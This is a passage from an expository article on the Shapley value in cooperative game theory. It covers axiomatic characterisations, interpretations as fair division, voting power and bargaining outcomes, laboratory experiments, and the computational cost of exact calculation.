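| Equal division among non-null players | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Additivity |
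| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | Efficiency |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | None |

Giving each player their contribution in one fixed order distributes the whole gain and gives null players nothing. A player's payoff in the sum of two games is also the sum of their payoffs in each. But this rule can give players 1 and 2 different amounts even though their gloves are identical.

Equal division gives each player v(N)/n. It violates the null player axiom, but this shows in the glove market only when someone with no gloves joins. This fourth person would collect a quarter of the dollar. Some people may want this, and other axioms allow it. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026) keep efficiency, symmetry and linearity, which is additivity plus the condition that multiplying all worths by a constant multiplies all payoffs by the same constant. They weaken the null player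 axiom. Adding a game in which a player is null may now change his payoff, but the change must be the same for all such games with the same worth of the grand coalition. The rules that satisfy these axioms are the mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division. In the glove game, an even mixture gives payoffs of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

Dividing the total equally among the non-null players fixes the case of the useless fourth person but violates additivity. Suppose player 3 has two left gloves, players 1 and 2 have one right glove each, and each pair earns a dollar. No player is null, so the rule pays each of them 2/3. But the game is the sum of u_{1,3} and u_{2,3}. In u_{1,3} player 2 is null, and the rule pays 1/2, 0 and 1/2 to players 1, 2 and 3. In u_{2,3} player 1 is null, and it pays 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Additivity therefore requires payments of 1/2, 1/2 and 1 in the combined game. These are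 also its Shapley values.

The Banzhaf value is symmetric and additive and pays null players nothing, but its payoffs do not generally sum to v(N).

### The objection to additivity

Most readers immediately accept efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, at least as conditions for dividing money. Serrano describes additivity, however, as a mathematical property that makes the solution simple to compute but has less normative content than the other axioms. Basteck and Huettner also find it less appealing.

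The classic statement of the objection is in *Games and Decisions* (1957), an early game theory textbook by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. They wrote that additivity is "not nearly so innocent as the other two" conditions, symmetry and efficiency. They argued that a game formed by merging two others has its own structure, and that players need not behave as if they were playing the two separately.

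Their example, with the players renumbered, is the market in which player 3 has two left gloves. Players 1 and 2 have no reason to cooperate in u_{1,3} alone or in u_{2,3} alone. They do in the combined game, because together they can keep player 3 from earning anything, and so can bargain with him as a pair over the two dollars. If the two sides split the money evenly, player 3 gets 1 and the others get 1/2 each, as under the Shapley value. But one could just as well split the money evenly among the three people, at 2/3 each.

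Luce and Raiffa gave a second example against the defence that an arbitrator should split by sides. Players 1 and 3 earn one dollar together, all three players earn two, and every other coalition earns nothing. Players 1 and 3 bargain with player 2 over the second dollar. Splitting it by sides gives player 2 half a dollar and the others 3/4 each. Splitting it by heads gives player 2 a third and the others 5/6 each, which is the Shapley value. So neither way of splitting agrees with the value in every game.

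In both examples, the value splits each dividend equally among the players it depends on. In the first, each dollar depends on two players. In the second, one dollar depends on two players and the other on all three. This is consistent, but it ignores that players 1 and 2 can gang up, as Luce and Raiffa complained. They still said that, if they had to arbitrate such a game, they would use the value "for lack of any explicit alternative".

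How much the objection matters depends on what the games represent. The Paris-Dauphine lecture notes describe additivity as desirable when worths are expected payoffs, as with the cricket toss, and when v and w are the costs of two separate services, since a town's bill for water and roads ought to be its water bill plus its road bill. They describe the axiom as open to question when the combined game may lead to behavior unrelated to behavior in either part.

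### Young's theorem

H. Peyton Young's 1982 working paper, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, and his 1985 article do without additivity. The working paper keeps efficiency and symmetry and replaces the other two axioms with strong monotonicity. This axiom requires that if player i's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in game v as in game w, his payoff in v is at least as large as in w. When his contributions are the same in both games, the condition applies in both directions, so his payoff must be the same too. This consequence, called marginality, means that a player's payoff may depend only on his own marginal contributions. It is the only part of strong monotonicity that the proof uses.

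Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. His proof begins with symmetric games, in which coalitions of the same size have the same worth. The players in such a game are interchangeable, so each gets an equal share of the total. Every other game is a symmetric game minus positive multiples of unanimity games. Raising each coalition's dividend to the largest dividend among coalitions of its size gives the symmetric game, and the multiples to subtract are the amounts by which the dividends were raised.

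In the glove game the dividends of the pairs are 1, 1 and 0. Raising the dividend of {1, 2} from 0 to 1 gives a symmetric game g in which any two players earn 1 and all three earn 3 − 1 = 2, so the glove game is g − u_{1,2}. Player 3 is outside {1, 2}, so his marginal contributions are the same in both games, 0 to the empty coalition and 1 to every other. Marginality therefore gives him the same payoff in both, which is 2/3 because the three players split 2 equally in g. Players 1 and 2 are interchangeable in the glove game, so they split the remaining 1/3 and get 1/6 each.

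The general proof repeats this step by induction on the number of unanimity games we subtract. We assume that the conditions determine every payoff when that number is at most k, and consider a game v for which we subtract k + 1 unanimity games, one for each of the coalitions R_1, …, R_{k+1}.

1. Take a player who is missing from at least one of these coalitions. Remove from v the terms for all the coalitions that he is not in. His marginal contributions stay the same, and the new game has at most k terms, so we already know his payoff in it. By marginality he gets the same in v.
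2. The players who belong to every one of the coalitions are interchangeable. They split whatever the others have left of v(N) equally.

Every payoff is now determined, and since the Shapley value satisfies the three conditions, the payoffs must be the Shapley values. Young did the induction for superadditive games. It stays within that class because each game is written as a symmetric game minus unanimity games, so removing a subtracted term adds a unanimity game back and keeps the game superadditive.

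Symmetry, efficiency and marginality together imply the null player axiom. A null player's contributions are the same as in a game where every coalition is worth 0. Symmetry and efficiency give everyone 0 in that game, so marginality gives the null player 0 in the original game. The three axioms also imply additivity, because the only rule that satisfies them is additive. Conversely, Young notes that marginality follows from Shapley's axioms. If player i's contributions are the same in v and w, then i is a null player in v − w and gets 0 there, so by additivity i's payoffs in v and w are equal. Marginality alone looks much weaker than additivity and the null player axiom together, and Young thought it only slightly stronger than the null player axiom.

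### What Young's conditions still assume

Luce and Raiffa's doubt remains, but it now applies to marginality. Compare the market where player 3 has two left gloves with u_{1,3}, where players 1 and 3 earn a dollar and player 2 is useless. Player 1's marginal contributions are the same in both: he adds 1 to any coalition that includes player 3 and 0 to any other. In u_{1,3} he gets half a dollar. Someone who thinks that equal shares of 2/3 are right in the larger market must therefore explain why player 1 should earn more because players 2 and 3 can also earn a dollar together. One answer is that player 1 now has an ally, but marginality excludes it.

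Player 3 gets 2/3 in both the symmetric game g, where the total is two dollars, and the glove game, where the total is one. Under marginality, his payoff cannot depend on the total or on whether the other two players could earn a dollar without him, as they can in g. Equal division violates marginality because it depends on the total.

Basteck and Huettner weakened the condition to constrained marginality, which fixes a player's payoff only when both his own contributions and v(N) stay the same. Equal division satisfies it. To single out the Shapley value for any number of players other than two, they add efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and a mild condition that no coalition can raise its total payoff by lowering its own worth while all other worths stay the same. Among efficient rules, constrained marginality is equivalent to reallocation-proofness, which means that a group cannot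 raise its total payoff by shifting credit among its own members if outsiders' contributions stay the same.

They illustrate this with a firm that advertises by search, display and email. Emails that follow up a search produce 12 conversions. If the managers of search and email agree to credit these 12 to email alone, email's Shapley value rises by 6 and search's falls by 6, so the pair gains nothing. If they also hide 12 of the conversions that display adds to email, the pair gains 2 in total and display loses 2. Among efficient and symmetric rules, only equal division resists this second kind of manipulation.

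*ESENSC* (2026) reviews another replacement for additivity, an axiom about two players instead of one. If the difference between what i and j add to each coalition is the same in two games, the difference between their payoffs must be the same too. Only the Shapley value satisfies this axiom together with efficiency and the null player axiom. The axiom follows from symmetry and additivity.

Roger Myerson's condition of balanced contributions, which the Paris-Dauphine lecture notes also state, requires that i would lose as much if j left the game as j would lose if i left. In the glove game, player 3 would fall from 2/3 to 1/2 if player 1 left, and player 1 would fall from 1/6 to 0 if player 3 left, so each would lose 1/6. This condition and efficiency are enough to determine the payoffs. Once we know the payoffs in all games with fewer players, balanced contributions fixes the difference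 between any two players' payoffs, and efficiency fixes the sum of all payoffs. This proof needs no symmetry axiom, but the rule has to cover games with different sets of players.

### Weber's probabilistic values

Efficiency hardly needs a defense when the players are dividing money, but it is less obvious when φ_i is what player i expects from the game before it starts, as Shapley intended. The players may well expect a total smaller than v(N), because agreement can fail. Luce and Raiffa called the assumption that the expectations sum to v(N) "an n-fold combination of wishful thinking". In *Probabilistic values for games*, Weber (1988) examined what each of Shapley's axioms contributes to deriving the value, adding efficiency late in the sequence.

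*Some properties for probabilistic and multinomial (probabilistic) values* lists the axioms Weber started from, which include linearity, the dummy player axiom and positivity. The dummy player axiom says that a player i who adds exactly v({i}) to every coalition gets v({i}). The null player axiom is the special case v({i}) = 0. Positivity says that no player gets a negative payoff in a game where adding a player never lowers a coalition's worth. A short proof shows that these axioms force each player's payoff to be an expected marginal contribution.

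By linearity, player i's payoff is a weighted sum of worths, φ_i(v) = Σ a_S v(S). Take a coalition S without i, and consider a game in which S and S ∪ {i} are worth 1 and all other coalitions are worth 0. Player i is null in it, so the weights of S and S ∪ {i} must cancel. We can therefore pair up the worths and write

φ_i(v) = Σ p_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

with the sum over coalitions S without i. In a game where i adds 1 to everyone he must get 1, so the numbers p_S sum to 1. And in a game where a coalition is worth 1 if it contains S and at least one more player, i adds 1 to S and nothing to any other coalition. His payoff there is p_S, which positivity keeps from being negative. So the p_S are probabilities.

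*Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games* (Weber, 1979) proves a similar theorem for simple games and treats the probabilities as the player's own beliefs. The player expects a growing coalition to invite him to join at some point, and p_S is the probability he assigns to that coalition being S. So far, the beliefs of different players need not be consistent. For example, players 1 and 2 may each be certain of arriving first.

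Efficiency makes the players' beliefs consistent with one another. Consider a game in which one coalition T, smaller than N, is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. The payoffs must sum to 0 because N is worth 0. Each member of T adds 1 if he joins the rest of T, and each outsider subtracts 1 if he joins T. The total probability that a member completes T must therefore equal the total probability that an outsider joins T next, so the growing group is as likely to reach T as to move on from it. When this holds for every T, the beliefs all describe one random process that adds players one at a time until all n have joined. According to *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value (2026)*, Weber proved that the values satisfying efficiency, linearity, the null player axiom and monotonicity are exactly these random-order values. The orders may have any probabilities, including probability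 1 for a single order.

Symmetry, in Shapley's version with relabeling, then makes p_S depend only on the size s of S, so we can write p_s. The balance for a coalition of t players becomes

t × p_{t−1} = (n − t) × p_t,

and the game in which only N is worth anything gives n × p_{n−1} = 1. For three players, p_2 = 1/3, then 2p_1 = p_2 gives p_1 = 1/6, and p_0 = 2p_1 gives p_0 = 1/3. These are the weights from the formula over coalitions, and for any n the same steps lead to s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. This is a second proof that the Shapley value is unique, and unlike the proof with unanimity games it shows where the factorials come from.

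### The Banzhaf value and inconsistent beliefs

Dropping efficiency but keeping symmetry leaves the semivalues, in which the weight of a coalition depends only on its size. According to *A Note on Multinomial Probabilistic Values*, the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue. In Weber's description of semivalues, the other players take uniformly random positions between 0 and 1, and player i joins those who stand before him. His own position corresponds to the shared chance of heads in the previous section's coin tosses. If his position is also uniformly random, his expected contribution is his Shapley value, and if it is always 1/2, his expected contribution is his Banzhaf value.

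The Banzhaf value calculates each player's average contribution as if that player arrived at the midpoint, with each other player equally likely to come before or after, but the players cannot all arrive at the midpoint at once. In the glove game, this gives player 3 a probability of 3/4 of completing the pair and players 1 and 2 a probability of 1/4 each. These add up to 5/4, although exactly one player will complete the pair. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) gives axioms for the Banzhaf value. *A Note on Multinomial Probabilistic Values* singles it out among the semivalues by a "total power" property, which comes close to stating the formula itself, since it requires the payoffs to add up to the sum of all the players' average contributions.

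People who use the Banzhaf value to measure voting power usually rescale the payoffs to sum to 1. The rescaled rule is efficient but no longer additive, because the scaling factor changes from game to game. Weber objected that rescaling adds up probabilities that belong to different people, "a probabilistic analogue of adding apples and oranges", and gave an example of the problems this causes.

Suppose three large shareholders hold 40, 30 and 20 percent of the votes, k small shareholders hold the remaining 10 percent, and a motion needs 55 percent. A player is pivotal if his vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Under the Banzhaf value, about half of the small shareholders are expected to be in favor already, which gives 5 percent of the votes. If the second and third large shareholders are also in favor and the first is not, the total is close to 55 percent. Each small shareholder's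 chance of being pivotal therefore shrinks only like 1/√k, and the sum of their values grows without limit as k increases. When the values are rescaled to sum to 1, the large shareholders have almost no power for large k.

If the largest shareholder buys a tiny stake from the small ones, the near-tie disappears, and the three large shareholders have rescaled Banzhaf values of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. These are the same as in the glove game, with the largest shareholder in the place of player 3. If he instead sells a tiny stake to the small shareholders, any two large shareholders can win, and each of the three has 1/3. So by this measure he has more power after selling than with exactly 40 percent. His Shapley value is 3/8, the other two large shareholders have 1/4 each, and the small shareholders have 1/8 in total. A tiny sale or purchase barely changes these Shapley values.

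## What the value can be taken to mean

The axioms determine a unique set of numbers but not how to interpret them. People read the Shapley value as a fair division of a joint gain, a measure of each player's power, or a forecast of what bargaining will yield. Serrano distinguishes between recommending payoffs and predicting them, and treats the value mainly as a recommendation. A case that counts against one reading may not count against the others, since a division can be fair even if hard bargainers would never agree to it.

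### A fair division

Shapley used the label "fair division" in a 1967 paper, where he compared the value with competitive wages for the landlord and his peasants. Another model in the paper is a better test of the label, because every player brings both land and labor. Many small farmers together own C units of land and L units of labor. A coalition with c units of land and l units of labor grows a crop of (c/C) × f(l), where f(l) is what l units of labor produce on the whole field. Half the land worked with half the labor yields less than half the crop, so the farmers grow more by pooling everything.

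Paying land and labor what the last unit of each adds would fail here as it did in the owner's workshop, since with f(l) = pl each would claim the whole crop. The value avoids this double claim. Shapley showed that a farmer with c_i units of land and l_i units of labor gets approximately

[A × c_i/C + (1 − A) × l_i/L] × f(L),

where A is the average of f(l) as l runs from 0 to L, divided by f(L). If f(l) = pl, then A = 1/2, and a family with 10 percent of the land and 30 percent of the labor gets 20 percent of the crop. If f grows only like the square root of labor, then A = 2/3 and the family's share falls to about 17 percent. Extra labor adds little in that case, so land counts for more. Shapley called the result a compromise between sharing by capital and sharing by labor.

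The division is fair only relative to the worths, which are calculated with ownership taken as given. With f(l) = pl, the landlord who owns the whole field gets half the crop without working. Someone who thinks the land should belong to everyone disagrees with the characteristic function, and no rule for dividing v(N) can resolve that disagreement. The view that a person who adds nothing should still get something conflicts with the null player axiom.

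People who divide money for others seem to hold a mixture of these views. *An experiment on the Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by de Clippel and Rozen in which subjects recommended payoffs for other people. Their recommendations fell between the Shapley value and equal division, so the subjects gave contributions some weight but not full weight.

### A measure of power

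In 1954, Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed using the value to measure power in committees. In a voting game, a player's marginal contribution is 1 if he is pivotal, meaning that he turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it, and 0 otherwise. Each order has exactly one pivotal player. A player's Shapley value is therefore the probability that he is pivotal in a random order. This probability is called the Shapley–Shubik index.

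Serrano computes it for four parliaments with 100 seats, where a bill needs 51 votes.

| Seats | Value of each large party | Value of the other parties |
|---|---|---|
| 90, and five parties with 2 | 1 | 0 each |
| 35, and five parties with 13 | 1/3 | 2/15 each |
| 48, 48, and four parties with 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 each |
| 46, 46, 5, and three parties with 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 for the party with 5, 0 for the rest |

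In the parliament with one party of 35 seats, the large party adds nothing if it arrives first or second, because even with one small party it has only 48 votes. It also adds nothing if it arrives fifth or sixth, because four small parties already have 52 votes. It is pivotal when it arrives third or fourth, which happens in a third of all orders. The five small parties share the remaining 2/3 equally, at 2/15 each. These values are close to the parties' shares of the seats.

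Suppose two parties have 48 seats each, four parties have one seat each, and a majority takes 51 votes. The Shapley values are then far from the seat shares. A one-seat party is pivotal only if exactly 50 votes are already present, which means one large party and two small ones. It must therefore arrive fourth, which has probability 1/6. Of the ten ways to choose which three of the other five parties come before it, six include exactly one large party. Its value is 1/6 × 6/10 = 1/10, ten times its share of the seats. The two large parties split the remaining 0.6 equally, so each has a value of 0.3, compared with a seat share of 0.48.

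Suppose that each large party loses two seats and one of the small parties gains all four. Any two of the three biggest parties then have a majority. A large party with all three single-seat parties has only 49 votes, so the single-seat parties can never turn a minority into a majority. Their values fall from 0.1 to 0 although they lost no seats, and the party with 5 seats is as powerful as each party with 46.

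The index can also show how little a vote is worth when other members have a veto. Suppose that a United Nations Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members. A non-permanent member is pivotal only if it arrives ninth, after all five permanent members, which happens in about 0.19 percent of orders. The ten non-permanent members together have less than 2 percent of the power, and each permanent member has about 19.6 percent. Analysts have also applied the index to the US Electoral College, which has too many orders to list.

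All of these numbers are calculated with every order equally likely, so they don't reflect who would be willing to work with whom. Suppose the two parties with 46 seats will never govern together as a pair. The party with 5 seats then needs one of them, and each of them needs it. The three parties' coalitions now have the same worths as in the glove game, and the value of the party with 5 seats rises from 1/3 to 2/3. The index measures the power that the voting rule and the seats give each party before political preferences are considered, which fits Hart's description of the value as an a priori evaluation.

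### Divisions that a coalition can upset

A party with a third of the power need not end up with a third of the cabinet posts, because the posts are divided by bargaining. Players who can bargain freely may refuse a division if some of them could do better by themselves. The core is the set of divisions of v(N) that give the members of every coalition S at least v(S) in total. If a division gives S less than v(S), the members of S can leave, earn v(S) and split it so that each gets more than before. The economist Francis Edgeworth had the idea for markets in 1881, and Donald Gillies introduced it to game theory in the 1950s.

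In the glove game, the Shapley division gives players 1 and 3 a total of 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6, but they can earn 1 by making a pair without player 2. If they share the extra 1/6 equally, player 1 gets 1/4 and player 3 gets 3/4. Player 2 now has nothing, so he can offer player 3 a little more than 3/4, player 1 can improve on that offer, and so on. The bidding stops only when player 3 gets everything. The definition of the core leads to the same answer. Players 1 and 3 must together get at least 1, which leaves nothing for player 2, and so must players 2 and 3, which leaves nothing for player 1. The core therefore contains only the division (0, 0, 1).

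This counts against the value as a forecast, at least where traders can freely switch partners, but not as a fair division, because stability and fairness are different. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, points out that many core payoffs would be hard to call fair. The core also leaves out the possibility that players 1 and 2 will bargain as a pair. Shapley argued that the value does not describe such maneuvers but does measure the coalition strengths that make them effective.

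The core is sometimes empty, and then it gives no forecast. In the parliament with seats of 35 and five times 13, suppose the largest party gets the whole prize. The five small parties can form a majority and take 1/5 each. The largest party can then offer two of them 1/3 each and keep 1/3 itself, but another coalition can improve on that division too. The core is empty in any voting game where no player belongs to every winning coalition. For each player, the others can win without him, so a division in the core must give them the whole prize and him 0. This can't hold for every player, because the shares must add up to the whole prize. Of the four parliaments, only the one with a 90-seat party has a nonempty core, and there both the core and the value give that party everything.

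In 1971 Shapley identified a class of games in which the value is always stable. A game is convex if a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one inside it:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) whenever S is contained in T and i is outside T.

In a convex game the Shapley value belongs to the core. If each player receives his marginal contribution in a given order, every coalition S gets at least its worth v(S). Each member of S joins the members of S who came before him, and perhaps some outsiders too. By convexity, he adds at least as much as he would without the outsiders, and without them the contributions of the members of S would add up to v(S). Every order therefore produces a division in the core. The Shapley value is the average of these divisions, so it also gives every coalition at least its worth.

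Chessa and colleagues give a convex example in which the players earn 20, 20 and 30 alone. Players 1 and 2 earn 45 together, players 1 and 3 earn 55, players 2 and 3 earn 60, and all three earn 100. The Shapley values are 28.33, 30.83 and 40.83. In the same order, the pairs get 14.17, 14.17 and 11.67 more than they could earn by leaving. The core is a hexagon, and its six corners are the divisions produced by the six orders of arrival.

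The game of the owner and his workers is also convex, so the division of the water plant's savings among the three municipalities is stable. The glove game is not convex, because player 1 adds 1 to player 3 but nothing to players 2 and 3 together. The game with a joint gain of 120 is not convex either, and its Shapley division gives players 1 and 2 only 85 together, although they could earn 90 by themselves. The only division in its core is 50, 40 and 30.

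### Offers that risk removal

People don't negotiate by arriving in random order and collecting what each of them adds, so a reader may doubt that the Shapley value could forecast anything. In 1953 the mathematician John Nash suggested addressing such doubts by writing down an explicit bargaining procedure and working out what self-interested players would do in it. *Bargaining and Value* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1996) does this for the Shapley value.

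Their procedure applies to games in which adding players never lowers a coalition's worth. It works as follows.

1. The rules pick one of the players still in the game at random, each with the same probability, to propose a division of what those players can earn together.
2. The others respond in turn. If all of them accept, they carry out the proposal and the game ends.
3. If anyone rejects it, then with probability ρ the same players start a new round. With probability 1 − ρ the proposer drops out, taking his resources with him, and gets only what he can earn alone. The others continue without him.

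In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing his own behavior at any stage. An equilibrium is stationary if proposals depend only on who is still in the game, and responses only on the amount offered. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that, for any ρ below 1, the only stationary equilibrium payoffs, averaged over the choice of proposer, are the Shapley values.

The reason is easiest to see when ρ = 0, so that a rejected proposer always drops out. Suppose there are two players, i and j. If i proposes, j will accept v({j}), which is what he would get by rejecting. Player i therefore keeps v({i, j}) − v({j}), his marginal contribution to j. Each player proposes half the time, so each player's expected payoff is his Shapley value.

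Now suppose that the result holds for n − 1 players. If player i proposes in a game of n players, the others know that after a rejection they would expect their Shapley values in the game without him. He offers them exactly these amounts, which sum to v(N∖{i}), and keeps v(N) − v(N∖{i}). Player i's expected payoff is therefore

(1/n) × [v(N) − v(N∖{i})] + (1/n) × the sum, over all other players j, of i's Shapley value in the game without j.

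The average over orders satisfies the same equation. Player i arrives last with probability 1/n and then adds v(N) − v(N∖{i}). Each other player j also arrives last with probability 1/n, and the rest have then arrived in a random order. The proposer in the bargaining corresponds to the last player to arrive.

In the glove game with ρ = 0, player 3 offers the others nothing when he proposes, because they can earn nothing without him. When player 1 proposes, he must offer players 2 and 3 half a dollar each and keeps nothing. When player 2 proposes, players 1 and 3 get half a dollar each. Player 3 expects (1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 2/3, and each of the others expects (0 + 0 + 1/2)/3 = 1/6.

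If ρ is close to 1, it matters much less who proposes. For ρ = 0.9, player 3 gets 0.70 when he proposes and 0.65 when someone else does. As ρ approaches 1, every proposal approaches the Shapley division.

This answers part of the objection. All the players agree at once, with nobody arriving in random order, and the average over orders comes from what each of them could expect if talks broke down. But the procedure has its own randomness, which affects the result. If player 1 always made the first offer in the glove game with ρ = 0, player 3 would get 1/2 instead of 2/3. Marginal contributions also matter because of the rule that a rejected proposer leaves with his resources.

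Other plausible rules can lead to payoffs other than the Shapley value. In Serrano's 1995 procedure, a randomly chosen broker names a price for every player's asset, and the prices sum to v(N). Each of the other players in turn either sells to him or buys any of the assets he still has, at those prices. The broker's best prices are always in the core, so in the glove game player 3 gets the whole dollar. Two markets with identical worths can therefore have different outcomes if their rules differ.

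The assumption of stationarity is less of a problem. Serrano reports that he and Vijay Krishna removed it and still found a unique outcome when ρ is at most 1/(n − 1), which for three players means that a rejected proposer drops out at least half the time. The result depends more on how players meet. In a procedure published by Faruk Gul in 1989, players meet in random pairs and buy out each other's resources, and payoffs in equilibria with immediate agreement approach the Shapley value as the loss from delay shrinks to zero. Lee (2013), in *Bargaining and Buyout*, let players choose their partners instead. He proved that, under a condition on how much they discount the future, no stationary equilibrium is efficient in any game, such as the glove game, where some coalition smaller than the full group has positive worth and some player adds worth to the coalition of all the others.

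Serrano hesitates to call such results a "foundation" for the value, since the word suggests a robustness that detailed bargaining procedures often lack. He thinks the word fits the axioms better. The bargaining result shows that self-interested bargaining can lead to the value under specific rules, but it gives no reason to expect the value where those rules do not hold.

### What bargainers do in the laboratory

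In *Effects of Group Size and Communication Availability On Coalition Bargaining*, Murnighan and Roth (1980) had 250 students play the glove game with shoes. The students bargained for ten rounds in groups of three to seven. In each group, one player owned a right shoe and the others each owned a left shoe, and any players who held a pair between them could sell it for 100 points. Players in half of the groups could send one another messages.

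| Players | Owner's value | Owner's average | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 67.8 | 57.7 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 80.5 | 77.2 |
| 5 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 83.2 | 71.8 |
| 6 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 71.5 |
| 7 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 95.4 | 78.8 |

The core predicts 100 for the owner of the right shoe in every group. The overall averages are much closer to the Shapley value, and they agree with an earlier experiment by the same researchers, *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study* (1977), in which the owner in groups of three got about 65. But the averages hide a difference between the conditions with and without messages. Without messages, the owner's payoff rose from round to round, and in groups of seven it was above 99 in four of the last five rounds, almost exactly what the core predicts. With messages, the weaker players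 could coordinate and kept the owner's payoff down.

The players did not agree on the Shapley division either. Only 17 of the 500 agreements included everyone, and nearly all the rest were between the owner and one other player, who left the others with nothing. Murnighan and Roth therefore treat the value as a prediction of average payoffs over many rounds. This matches a result Alvin Roth proved in 1977, that the value is what playing the game is worth to a risk-neutral player, and it is close to Shapley's original question.

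Chessa and colleagues tested the Hart and Mas-Colell procedure, with ρ = 0, on 80 students who played four convex games in groups of four. In equilibrium everyone agrees at once, but the players formed the grand coalition only 61.9 percent of the time. When they did, payoffs were closer to equal division than to the equilibrium in three of the four games. In those three games, proposers asked for more than their Shapley values but took only 35 to 67 percent of the extra that the equilibrium would have given them. They also seemed reluctant to offer nothing to a null player.

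In a rival procedure devised by Eyal Winter, players take turns announcing what they demand for joining a coalition. It has the same expected equilibrium payoffs, but the 96 players who tried it formed the grand coalition only 40.1 percent of the time. When they did, average payoffs did not differ significantly from the Shapley values in three of the four games. In *An experimental Nash program*, Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) compared such procedures with looser forms of bargaining and found that players who could chat freely more often divided the gain equally.

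## Exact computation and its limits

The largest bargaining groups in the laboratory had seven players, which gives 5,040 orders and 128 coalitions, few enough for a computer to go through instantly. With 51 players, as in the US Electoral College, a computer cannot go through all the orders or even all the coalitions, so an exact answer depends on finding structure in the game that shortens the calculation.

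### Counting the work

The natural unit of work is one evaluation, meaning one computation of v(S) for one coalition S. An evaluation is a short sum of votes in a voting game, but it can be a large task in other games, such as designing the cheapest water plant for a group of towns. The times in this table assume a million evaluations per second and one evaluation for each coalition.

| Players | Orders, n! | Coalitions, 2ⁿ | Time for all coalitions |
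|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1,048,576 | 1 second |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10³² | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 18 minutes |
| 51 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁶ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 71 years |
| 100 | 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

With 20 players, each order passes through 20 coalitions, so going through all the orders would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ evaluations of a coalition's worth, although there are only about a million coalitions.

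The formula over coalitions avoids summing over all n! orders, but Illés and Kerényi (2019) point out in *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling* that it still does not help when n is large enough. The work doubles with each additional player, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more players.

### Evaluating each coalition once

The direct algorithm evaluates each coalition once and uses its worth for all n players. If we applied the formula to each player separately, we would evaluate every coalition n times.

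1. Start a running total of 0 for each player.
2. Go through the nonempty coalitions one at a time, and compute v(S) for each.
3. Add [(s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!] × v(S) to the total of every member of S.
4. Subtract [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × v(S) from the total of every player outside S.

After every coalition has been processed, the totals are the Shapley values. Steps 3 and 4 use the two weights from the formula over coalitions. The worth v(S) counts positively for a member of S because it is the worth after he joins the other s − 1 members, and negatively for an outsider because it is the worth before he joins.

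In the glove game, just three coalitions have a worth other than 0.

| Coalition | Worth | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | 1 | +1/6 | −1/3 | +1/6 |
| {2, 3} | 1 | −1/3 | +1/6 | +1/6 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | +1/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 |
| Total | | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The first two rows each sum to 0. The same is true for every coalition S except N, because its members together gain v(S)/C(n, s) and the outsiders together lose the same amount. The algorithm therefore in effect starts from an equal division of v(N), and each smaller coalition then moves some money from its outsiders to its members.

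The algorithm takes 2ⁿ − 1 evaluations and n times as many additions or subtractions. For 20 players, that is about 1 million evaluations and 21 million additions or subtractions. It needs to store only the n totals, since it can discard each worth after using it. Computing the dividends first would not reduce the work, since a general game also has 2ⁿ − 1 of them.

### Why an exact method needs every worth

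Suppose that we know nothing about v except what evaluations tell us. Then no exact method can use fewer than 2ⁿ − 1 evaluations.

A method that computes the Shapley value exactly for every game must evaluate every nonempty coalition. If it gives an answer for some game without evaluating a nonempty coalition S, it gives the same answer when v(S) is raised by c > 0 and all other worths stay the same, because the results of its evaluations do not change. But every member's Shapley value rises by c(s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!, and every outsider's falls by c × s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. Neither weight is ever 0, so the answer is wrong in at least one of the two games. Choosing each coalition based on earlier results does not help, because those results are the same in both games.

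In the glove game, we could evaluate every coalition except {1, 2} and still not know the players' Shapley values. If that pair were worth 1 instead of 0, any two players could earn the dollar and each player's value would be 1/3. Every nonempty coalition affects each player's value, so finding one player's value takes as many evaluations as finding everyone's.

Knowing something about v in advance can reduce the number of evaluations, but sometimes not by much. Suppose we know that adding members to a winning coalition in a 20-player voting game never makes it lose. If all coalitions of 11 or more players win and all coalitions of 9 or fewer lose, each coalition of exactly 10 can win or lose independently of the others, so an exact method must evaluate all 184,756 of them.

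This argument rules out only exact answers. Changing the result of one of those coalitions of 10 moves each player's value by about 0.0000005, which hardly matters if three decimal places are enough.

### Games with short descriptions

Most large games that people want to solve come with a short description rather than a list of 2ⁿ unrelated numbers. A voting game, for example, is described by each player's number of votes and the number needed to win. In *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) asked how hard the Shapley value is to compute for such games. They noted that there is little to study when the input is the full list of worths, because reading the list already takes about as long as solving the problem.

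They also cared about the answer for more than convenience, because they saw "something obviously unfair about a concept of 'fairness' that requires a supercomputer" to check or produce a division.

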